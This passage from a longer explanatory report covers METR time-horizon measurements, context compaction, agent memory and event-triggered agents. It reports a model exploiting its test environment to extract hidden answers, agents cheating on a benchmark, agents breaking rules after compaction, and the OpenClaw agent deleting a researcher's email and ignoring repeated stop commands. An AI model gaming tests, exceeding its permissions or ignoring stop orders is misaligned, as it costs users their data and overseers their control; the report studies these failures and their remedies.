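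In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The first estimate of the doubling time for time horizons, in 2025, was seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to 131. In the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

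Agents have improved less on work that code can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are a particular problem because METR has fewer of them and has more often had to guess how long a person would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,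 Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited the test environment. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

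Successive doublings of the time horizon also don't reflect equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

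### Half the time or four times in five

A 50% success rate is a convenient point on the curve, but few people would accept it from an agent that pays invoices. METR also publishes horizons at 80%, which are much shorter. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review, though the agent would still fail one in five tasks of that length. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons do. The 99% horizon could therefore double as fast as the others and still be only minutes long.

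An 80% success rate also seems much harder to reach in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models in September 2026, Naam projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes.

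Part of this gap comes from how the figures were compared. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability, and METR did not measure it. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratio for OpenAI was 33. That is still large, and METR's own research is consistent with a gap in this direction. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when somebody judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

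### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's curves seem to offer a way to test *p*<sup>*n*</sup> on realistic work. If an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, its success rate should halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as a radioactive material decays. With a half-life of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

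The philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that this explained METR's data well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts what happened next. Other researchers fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*κ*</sup>)

Here *s* sets the timescale and *κ* sets the shape. The hazard is constant when *κ* is 1, falls as the task goes on when *κ* is below 1, and rises when *κ* is above 1. In one analysis, *κ* was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on."

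The GPT-5 figures show why a constant hazard looked wrong. Given GPT-5's half-life of 137 minutes, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. Success falls faster than predicted at first, and more slowly later.

Zhao proves that curves like these can't show whether the hazard falls within a task, because they compare different tasks with each other. If the hazard did fall, as Ord's revised view holds, an agent that had worked well for an hour would be safer in its second hour, so a person could concentrate on supervising the start of each run.

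#### Two kinds of task

Imagine that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard within each task is constant. An evaluator who can't tell the two kinds apart sees only the average:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent loss per hour since the previous row |
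|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

The agent fails about 8% of the easy tasks and 75% of the hard ones in every hour, however long it has been working. The last column still falls from 42% to 8% because nearly all the successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks, which brings the average hazard closer to theirs.

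METR's tasks vary a lot in how hard they are for a model, even when they take people about the same time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If tasks of the same length were all equally hard for GPT-5, far more would have had mixed results.

A mixture of tasks can even hide a rising hazard. In Zhao's model, each task has a fixed difficulty that multiplies its hazard throughout. Under this model, the fitted *κ* is only a minimum for the true shape within a task. A fit of 0.8 could come from a true value of 0.8, 1 or 2, which would mean a falling, constant or rising hazard, respectively.

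Zhao offers a quick check for the type of curve METR fits. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, all three remain possible. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which is 18% of its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, so we can't settle the question from its curve.

#### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In the example with two kinds of task, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.92² and 0.25², which is 45%. One run of a two-hour task also succeeds 45% of the time, because with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run.

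If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs should both succeed more often than a single two-hour run. If the hazard falls, they should do so less often. In Zhao's model, where *k* is the true shape within a task, the chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed is

*S*(2<sup>1/*k*</sup> · *t*)

With *k* = 2, for example, an agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice in a row as to succeed once at a task that takes 1 hour 25 minutes.

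METR runs each task several times, so researchers can apply this to its data. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who looked for the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's first set of tasks and 2.39 times shorter on the expanded set. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the measured ratios correspond to a *k* of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises. An anonymous paper that estimated the spread of difficulty in METR's data also found values of *k* above 1.

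So the same data that seemed to show a falling hazard now seem to show a rising one. But this reading holds only if runs are independent once the task is fixed, the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the start of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao calls the last condition the prefix assumption.

#### The same first steps in a longer task

The prefix assumption could fail if longer tasks are harder from the start. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing a one-hour task, but a 20% chance of failing in each hour of a two-hour task, perhaps because a bigger project has more files to keep track of. Two runs of the one-hour task would both succeed 81% of the time, while one run of the two-hour task would succeed 64% of the time. The hazard would appear to rise under the repeated-runs test, even though it is constant within each task.

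METR's data can't rule this out, because they record only whether an agent completed a task, and no task appears at two lengths. Zhao therefore ran four experiments on a generated task in which a program could check every step. Two open reasoning models from different families attempted the same problems in two versions, one with twice as many steps as the other. Zhao then compared accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Zhao fixed the plan for each experiment in advance.

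In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those shared steps in the longer version, where more work was to follow. For the first model, most of the drop seemed to come from longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. For the second, the lists accounted for about half of the drop, and the request for more steps also had an effect.

For the first model, Zhao could also compare estimates based on final results with estimates that followed individual runs. The final results made the hazard seem to rise more steeply than it did within the runs. If METR's tasks behave the same way, at least part of the rising hazard in its data comes from long tasks being harder throughout. Nobody has shown that METR's tasks do behave this way, since a generated task with lists is very different from a day of software work.

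The adding task gives more direct evidence about hazard, because Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy in round 100 after a history with no errors. Accuracy had fallen in the smaller models but hardly at all in the largest, so the hazard within a run may depend on the model as much as on the task. To find out whether this is true of real work, evaluators would have to record progress during the run as well as the final result. For example, they could give a coding agent tasks with comparable first hours but different total lengths, and check whether it has found the fault after an hour.

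## What an agent remembers during a run and between runs

An agent an hour into a task can build on its earlier work only if the next call to the model includes some record of that work. Developers call several kinds of record "memory". The context contains the exact text of the run so far, up to the limit of the context window. A summary can replace that text when it gets too long, but it leaves things out. Files and databases outside the model can hold much more and still exist after the run ends, but they affect the model only when part of their content enters the context.

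*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines long-term memory as whether information from one step or session is still available in a later one. This is different from the size of the context window. A model with a million-token window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. Even a model with a small window can have it if the harness saves notes.

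### How compaction works

Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary so a run can continue. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the company's servers summarize the conversation when the input passes a set number of tokens. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers the same feature on Amazon's cloud, adds that later requests leave out every message before the summary.

The run in the earlier cost example, which started at 5,000 tokens and added 2,000 per step, would pass a threshold of 160,000 tokens at its 79th call. If the summary is 3,000 tokens long, the context shrinks to about 8,000, and the run has room for about 76 more steps before the harness has to compact again.

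*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually compact the context when the window is 90% to 95% full. But *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems often compact well before the window is full, because models get worse at using the context as it gets longer.

The model that does the work often writes the summary too. Salle and colleagues print the prompt they used to request a summary of what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. They also request technical decisions and any "constraints, or preferences that should persist". A person can read such a summary and look for gaps, but OpenAI's version produces an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer can't check it for a missing instruction.

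### What a summary tends to drop

Compaction often does little harm to the work itself. Salle and colleagues triggered it at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The tasks had one fixed objective, and the agent could recover its progress by rereading the files it had written.

Rules fared worse. In one benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but can't look inside. The prompt sets three rules: the agent must write its own implementation, must not copy the original and must not use the internet. On average, the first summary of a run omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that disappears once is unlikely to come back. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Some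 agents cheated on this benchmark, but they started before the first compaction, so the omitted rules can't explain the cheating.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could do or change.

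A restriction is easily lost from a summary because it doesn't affect the task until the agent is about to breach it. Suppose an agent is checking 200 invoices, and the clerk has told it not to pay any without asking. The instruction doesn't affect the price checks, so a summary might list only 120 invoices checked, nine discrepancies found, and payment as the next stage. The agent can carry on from that summary, and may then pay without asking. It could recover a missing price by reopening the order, but if the clerk's instruction was only in the chat, the agent has no file to find it in and no reason to look.

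### What agents do after the rule is gone

Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that compaction can silently erase safety constraints. The evidence comes from *Governance Decay*, by a different Chen (2026), which tested seven models on nine rules. In each test, the agent received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, did a stretch of harmless work, and then received a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Code checked whether the agent's tool request contained the forbidden action.

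| Condition | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in the full context | 0% |
| Rule given, then context compacted | 30% |
| Context compacted, rule added back word for word | 0% |

The rate of rule-breaking after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Chen had three other models judge whether the summary still included the rule in 81 of the compacted runs. None of the 18 agents whose summaries were judged to include the rule broke it, compared with 40% of the other 63. Chen then tested the rule's effect more directly by editing a summary given to GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary.

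GLM-5.1 got a perfect score because of the summaries it wrote, not because it was more cautious. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in 53% of runs. A developer who tests an agent and later switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make the agent much less safe, even if nothing else changes.

Compaction raised the breach rate by 50 percentage points for rules that a company had simply chosen, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Training gives a model some reason to refuse such actions even when the rule is missing, but it can't do that for a limit that one company set last week.

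The 30% figure depends on the length of the summaries, which Chen deliberately kept short. The breach rate fell from 28% to 7% as the word limit rose from 15 to 300. Repeated compaction raised it, to 78% after four rounds. Chen also suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek-V4 broke rules more often after compaction than when it had received none. But that difference, about 16 runs out of 27 against 10, could be chance, and the seven models together broke rules less often after compaction than when they had received none.

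### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent, she wrote, "lost my original instruction".

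A screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out old mail. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and a minute later she wrote "Do not do that". She told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. A comment in one of the agent's commands excluded recent mail and anything on a list of emails to keep.

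The explanation is Yue's own. Before the incident she had deleted all the notes she could find with instructions to "be proactive", and she said afterwards that she might have missed something. The lost instruction would explain why nothing held the agent back, but a leftover note could have helped prompt it to act.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and had a similar instruction to wait. After compaction, it received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", with no approval for any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of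 the other 75 (37%).

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, a weaker recovery than in Chen's tests. One reason may be that the summary had changed the task as well as the rule. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. A reminder to wait would then conflict with the task described in the summary.

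In a broader test, Wang and colleagues found that summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with 81% in real coding sessions. They mostly used smaller models and inserted many of the instructions into long conversations about other things, so current commercial agents probably keep more than 17%. Both studies found that instructions about how to work were among the easiest to lose.

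### Forgetting a rule and pursuing a different goal

The survey treats lost constraints as one cause of goal drift, a gradual shift in what an agent is trying to achieve. Keeping the two apart seems more useful, because they may need different remedies. An agent that has forgotten a rule to ask before acting may still be doing the job it was given, and restoring the rule can be enough. But an agent whose goal has drifted is working towards something else, as when it begins a literature review for a research project and ends up treating the review as the whole purpose.

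*Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift in simulated stock trading. Some stocks served the agent's assigned goal and others served a competing one. The agent drifted through action if it bought stocks that served the competing goal, or saved money it should have invested in the assigned one. It drifted through inaction if it failed to sell stocks it had bought for a temporary purpose once that purpose ended.

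*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a similar simulation, where the goal was to maximise a hedge fund's profits. The models held to the goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. Restating the goal may not be enough to prevent this, since the agent had already received it. Similarly, in the adding task, a record full of wrong sums made further wrong sums more likely. A company that lets a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it runs the same risk.

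### Notes for a later session

An agent can write a file listing what it has finished, what remains and what it has learned, so that a new session can read it and continue the work. OpenClaw keeps such notes in a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that this file survives compaction, whereas Yue had given her instruction in the chat. After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into its memory.

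A large store of notes won't fit into the context, so the system has to search it. Generative Agents, an influential design that the survey describes, ranks notes by how recent, important and relevant they are. But a relevant note may be out of date. In one benchmark that the survey cites, facts changed over time, and seven systems averaged only 27.9% accuracy.

A wrong note can cause an agent to repeat a mistake in later sessions. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's invoice and records €126 as the agreed price of a chair, though the order says €120. Next month, in a new session, the agent compares another invoice with the note, finds the same price, and approves it. A person reviewing that session would see a correct comparison, so the error continues until somebody checks the note against the order.

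Summaries cause the same problem within a run. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that a summary can contain a plan the model made up while writing it, which the agent can't later distinguish from an established fact. Most of the 29 compaction prompts in its survey ask for decisions and next steps, where such plans can appear. The paper proposes checking the summary against the history during compaction and removing entries the history doesn't support. A later session that has only the note can't repeat this check, so it helps to record where each fact came from.

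Salle and colleagues saved the agent's full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but this didn't improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark. An agent may not search the file for a rule if it doesn't know the rule is missing.

### Rules in text and rules in code

A rule is safer in some places than others:

| Where the rule is | What happens to it in compaction | What can still go wrong |
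|---|---|---|
| A chat message | It survives only if the summary repeats it | The agent carries on without it |
| A notes file | The file survives | Nothing loads the file, or the note is out of date |
| A system prompt, or text the harness adds back | The model receives it again in full | The model doesn't follow it |
| The harness's code | Nothing | The code doesn't recognise a forbidden action |

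In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra breaches when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but breaches rose by 45 percentage points when the rule came from a memory entry that the harness compacted. So a rule in a file like MEMORY.md is protected only if the harness reloads it after compaction.

The harness can also keep a separate list of rules and add it after every summary. Chen's version used about 47 tokens and didn't stop agents from doing permitted work. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect instructions from the user's messages as they arrived. It captured more than 90% of them, and the agent's model then chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of test questions. That is a large improvement, but a company might not accept a 4% failure rate for payments.

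Rules in code don't depend on the model remembering or obeying them. Anthropic's harness can refuse requests or hold them for approval, as in the refund example, and developers can also write a hook that inspects each request and can stop it before it runs. By default, the harness refuses a request if no rule allows the tool and the developer hasn't provided a way to approve it. Under such a rule, an agent that had forgotten Yue's instruction could still request to delete an email, but the harness would block the deletion.

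The code has to block every route to the forbidden action, though. Yue's agent deleted mail by running commands on the computer, so blocking a tool called "delete email" would not have stopped it if it could still run any command. Code also works best for rules with a clear test. The program that counted breaches in Chen's experiment could have blocked the same requests, because it only had to check details such as an address or an amount. Code that decides whether €90 is a fair delivery charge would be much harder to write. An accounts department could reasonably put "no payment without approval" in the harness and leave "question unusual delivery charges" in the agent's instructions.

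## Runs started by events: files, messages and schedules

In most of the examples so far, a run began because somebody typed a request. The accounts department could instead have its agent start whenever an invoice arrives, even at night. The rule that starts such a run is called a trigger, and it has three parts: an event, such as a new file appearing in a folder; a condition the event must meet, such as the file being a PDF; and an action, which here is starting the run. Developers call the content that comes with the event, such as the text of the invoice, the payload.

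Rules like this are much older than language models. Since the 1970s, Unix computers have used a program called cron to run commands at set times. Agent products accept schedules in cron's notation, where `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9 a.m. from Monday to Friday. In the late 1980s, a database research project called HiPAC described rules in terms of events, conditions and actions, so that a database could, for example, reorder a part when stock fell below a minimum. Such rules can now start an agent instead of running a fixed command.

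Conditions are usually ordinary code, and mistakes in them are easy to miss. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a developer can limit runs to proposed code changes whose titles match a pattern. The pattern has to match the whole title, so `hotfix` matches only a title that is exactly that word, and matching every title that contains the word requires `.*hotfix.*`. With the wrong pattern, no run starts, so the developer has no failed run to notice.

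### What starts a run and who chooses its steps

People sometimes call software an agent just because it works when nobody is there. But what starts a run and who chooses its steps are separate questions:

| | Code fixes the steps | The model chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **A person starts the run** | A clerk presses a button, and a program compares an invoice with its order and has a model draft an email | A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" |
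| **An event starts the run** | A new file in Google Drive makes a program create a page in a note-taking app | An alert about a website failure starts an agent that looks for the cause |

The Google Drive example comes from Replit, a coding platform where users can add a model to such a program to summarise or classify the file. The program is still a workflow after the model is added.

A fixed workflow isn't necessarily safer than an agent. The script from earlier that pays an invoice whenever a model answers "match" has fixed steps, but if a new file starts it, the company can pay a supplier before anybody knows the invoice exists. An agent started by events lacks two safeguards: a person who knows the run is happening and has usually seen what went into it, and fixed steps that somebody can read in advance.

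### Agents that are asleep most of the time

An always-on agent isn't always running. According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers from 13 November, it spends most of its time asleep and uses no tokens. An event wakes it, it does one run, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. The loop inside the run is the same as in any other agent. The guide lists five parts that surround it:

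- an event inbox, which holds events until the agent can deal with them
- timers, which wake the agent at chosen times
- memory, which carries information from one run to the next
- permissions, which limit what the agent can do
- an outbox, which delivers its work to the user

With an inbox, a small program called a handler writes each event to a list, usually in a database. Another program, the worker, reads from the list and starts the runs. The list also records the status of each event, so an unfinished one is still there after a crash. The inbox replaces a simpler design in which every source of events starts the agent directly, so two events at the same moment can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event.

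These agents are much cheaper to run if they sleep between events. In *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, Baeke (2026) describes building personal assistants that would have spent 99% of their time waiting for a message. Keeping a machine running for each would have wasted money, and starting a fresh one for every request would have lost the assistant's files and installed tools. Baeke instead used a service that suspends a machine and later restores it as it was. Each assistant is awake for a few minutes a day. *Long-running agents*, a guide from Cloudflare, which hosts websites and software, gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time. Only about 100 of them need computing power at any moment.

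When an agent sleeps, it also loses anything its program hasn't saved. On Cloudflare's system, that includes open connections and ordinary timers. A schedule survives only because the system writes it to a database. If a developer instead uses the programming language's own timer to wake the agent next Monday, the timer will be lost when the agent sleeps and won't wake it.

The model also needs a record of what it was doing, and Cloudflare describes three ways to provide one. The harness can resend the whole earlier conversation, which is simple but uses the most tokens, and after a long sleep the cheaper cached copy has probably expired. The agent can write a short note before it sleeps on what it is waiting for and what to do if the result is good or bad. Or it can keep a structured plan with the current step marked, which Cloudflare considers the most robust method.

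In its guide, Anthropic attributes the recent interest in always-on agents to its models' better judgement and to falling costs. Switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and saved 40% on typical work. The guide is also marketing for these models, but lower costs matter more for an agent that starts dozens of runs a day than for one that a person starts twice a week.

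### An invoice arrives at night

Suppose the supplier's computer uploads the €5,130 invoice for the 40 chairs to a shared folder at 2:10 in the morning.

1. The folder's software sends the handler a message with the file's name and a unique event number.
2. The handler checks that the file is a PDF in the right folder, writes the event to the inbox and confirms that it has received the message.
3. The worker marks the event as in progress and starts a run. The agent's standing instructions are to compare each new invoice with its order and prepare a payment request.
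4. The agent reads both documents and finds a difference of €330. It then searches the department's email and finds that a colleague had agreed to €126 per chair, but it finds nothing about a delivery charge.
5. It looks up the delivery note, which lists 40 chairs.
6. It writes a payment request for €5,040, with a note about the other €90, and the outbox sends this to the clerk.
7. The worker marks the event as done, and the agent goes back to sleep.

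The agent chose what to do in steps 4 to 6, and ordinary code ran the other steps. With a different invoice, the agent might have skipped the email search or asked the supplier for a corrected copy.

At nine o'clock the clerk reads the request and approves it. The approval is a new event, but it doesn't have to start another agent run. Ordinary code can make the payment, so the agent never needs a tool that moves money.

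An agent may also have to wait much longer. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. In the meantime, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question, or not answer.

### Incomplete, repeated and overlapping events

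Each step in the invoice example can fail in ways that a clerk would probably notice. Most of these problems and their remedies are familiar from older software.

#### A half-uploaded file

Some software reports a new file as soon as it appears in a folder, before the upload is complete. An incomplete PDF will usually cause an error when opened. But an incomplete spreadsheet may open normally and list only 120 of 200 invoices, and the agent would then work correctly from a partial list. The usual remedy is for the sender to upload the file under a temporary name and rename it when the upload finishes, with a condition that stops temporary names from starting a run. If the company doesn't control the sender, the handler can wait until the file stops growing, although a stalled upload would also pass that test.

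#### The same event twice

A sender that gets no confirmation sends its message again, because either the message or the confirmation may have been lost. The inbox may then receive the same event twice. Rémi Louf, chief executive of the AI company dottxt, warns on The Typical Set that the workplace chat service Slack will do this. The remedy is to give every event a unique key and ignore any event whose key is already in the inbox. This makes adding an event to the inbox idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

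Unique keys catch repeated messages, but if the supplier sends the same invoice again on Friday as a reminder, that is a new event with a new key. To catch the duplicate invoice, code has to compare the supplier's name and the invoice number with those in earlier requests.

#### Two runs at once

Suppose the supplier sends one invoice for a first delivery of 25 chairs and, a minute later, another for all 40. If two runs start together, each finds that the company has paid nothing towards the order, and each requests a payment. A lock prevents this by letting only one run at a time work on a given order. Louf recommends locking the specific thing that agents share, so invoices for other orders don't have to wait.

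Sometimes it is better to cancel the older run. GitHub's *Concurrency Control* describes how the code-sharing site's agents do this when they review a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). If the programmer adds new code, the review of the old version is useless, so the new run cancels the old one. By default, GitHub doesn't cancel runs started by bug reports or schedules. A run that has already sent half its emails shouldn't stop just because another event has arrived.

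#### A crash in the middle

If the worker crashes during a run, the inbox still shows the event as in progress, and no worker may ever finish it. Louf's remedy is a lease, a claim on the event that expires unless the worker keeps renewing it. After a crash, the lease expires and another worker takes over. But a worker that has only lost its connection may still be working when its lease expires, so two runs could handle the same event. Leases therefore need to be combined with locks or unique keys.

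#### An output that starts another run

If the agent saves an annotated copy of each invoice in the same folder, the copy is a new PDF, so it starts another run, which saves another copy. If each run takes two minutes, there are 720 runs a day. If each run saves two files, the number of runs doubles every round, and the tenth round after the first has 1,024. A limit on the steps in each run doesn't help, because every run is short and ends normally.

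Saving the copies in a different folder is enough here. More generally, a trigger can ignore events that the agent caused. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that actions by the site's standard automation account don't start other agent runs, which prevents endless loops. GitHub also limits how often runs can start and how much each can write.

These protections can interfere with each other. Some of GitHub's agents post through a different account, and their comments do count as events. In one case, an agent's comment started the same automation again, and the new run cancelled the one still in progress. GitHub fixed this by putting runs started by the agent's own comments in a separate group.

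### Why an agent is harder to restart

After a crash, the worker has to decide how much of the run to repeat. Prakash describes a method called durable execution, in which the system records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program restarts from the beginning but uses the recorded results instead of repeating completed steps.

This works well if the code sets the steps in advance. Suppose step 6 is always the payment request. The record normally shows whether it has happened. If a crash comes after the program sends the request but before the system records it, the program resends it with the same key, and the payment system ignores the duplicate.

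An agent that starts again may take a different route. In the invoice example, the first attempt found the email about the higher price and requested €5,040. The second attempt might skip the email search and request €4,800. If the key includes the amount, the payment system treats these as separate requests, and the supplier could receive €9,840. If the key is only the step number, step 6 of the second attempt might be an email to the supplier, which the system would skip because it already completed a step 6 in the first attempt.

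One remedy is to record the model's responses along with the results of its tools. The restarted run then repeats the first run's choices up to the crash, and only the last action is in doubt. For that action, the key can describe its purpose, such as "payment for invoice 1042", so that the payment system rejects a second request even if the amount has changed. An email has no such natural key, but the agent can check the sent folder before writing to the supplier again, which a rigid script does only if its programmer thought of it.

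Saving progress only at certain points leaves larger gaps. The sample code in Cloudflare's guide saves its progress before and after it hands a task to a second agent. If the system crashes while the second agent is working, the code starts the whole task again, and any emails that agent has sent could go out twice. Cloudflare says developers have to decide for themselves what recovery should mean.

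Following the old choices can also be wrong. Prakash warns that durable execution doesn't make a run correct, partly because the world changes while an agent waits. The supplier may have sent a corrected invoice since the crash. For interrupted chat replies, Cloudflare suggests keeping what the model had written but not continuing automatically if more than a few minutes have passed. A payment agent needs a similar check, because trusting the old record is the safest way to avoid repeating an action, but that record may be out of date.

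### Products in 2026

Several companies now sell agents that start on events. *Automations*, Cursor's documentation for a feature of its coding tool, has one of the longest lists of triggers. Runs can start on a schedule or when someone opens a pull request, a service reports an error or outage, or a person reacts to a Slack message with a particular emoji. Claude Code can start runs on a schedule, in response to GitHub events, or at the request of other software. Anthropic used to call these saved jobs routines and now calls them scheduled tasks, including those that have no schedule.

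GitHub (2026) released a preview of its own system, Agentic Workflows, in February. A developer writes one text file with settings at the top and instructions in ordinary English below. Microsoft Research's *Safe Agentic Automation* gives a complete example in which a new issue (a bug report or request) starts the agent. The agent is allowed to read everything, but it can only output a comment. It is told to analyse the issue and ask for more details if it is unclear.

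Despite the name, these are agents as defined here, because the model chooses its steps. GitHub recommends fixed steps for work such as building, testing and deploying software, and agents for work that needs interpretation. A developer can combine the two, for instance by having code collect data before the agent starts.

The products differ in what one run passes to the next. Claude Code normally starts a new session for each GitHub event, so two quick updates to a pull request produce two independent runs. Cursor's agents keep notes between runs by default. An automation can also continue with the same agent in later runs, so a run marked as finished doesn't mean the job is over, and no signal identifies the last run. Cursor advises developers to keep checking for ten minutes after the latest run ends, and says another could still start after that.

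They also differ in how they handle repeated and missed events. For some of Cursor's automations, a repeated request with the same key and content reuses the first run, and a request with the same key but different content gets an error. Claude Code drops GitHub events beyond an hourly limit. If the connection to GitHub expires, a scheduled task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns itself off. The inbox in Anthropic's own guide is meant to prevent such losses. A lost event hardly matters for a nightly summary of bug reports, but an accounts department that needs every invoice processed would have to keep its own list of invoices and compare it with the runs.

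GitHub's system restricts output the most. By default, the agent has read-only access. It records its proposed comment or code change, and a separate program with limited permissions cleans up the text and posts it. The agent can therefore crash or restart several times before anything becomes public. Developers can bypass the separate program by giving the agent write access.

A run can also get stuck because nobody is there to respond. In May 2026, Anthropic said that routines never stopped to ask for approval. But under the current rules, a second model allows or blocks risky actions. After repeated blocks, the run waits for a person to answer, which may take hours if the task started at two in the morning.

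Similar products for personal use have spread quickly. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) counts OpenAI's Dots among nine such agents that launched or changed significantly during the year. According to its summary, these agents have their own computing resources and access to the user's email, calendar and files. They start on schedules or triggers without a prompt, and some can spend money.

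### Noticing events in a chat

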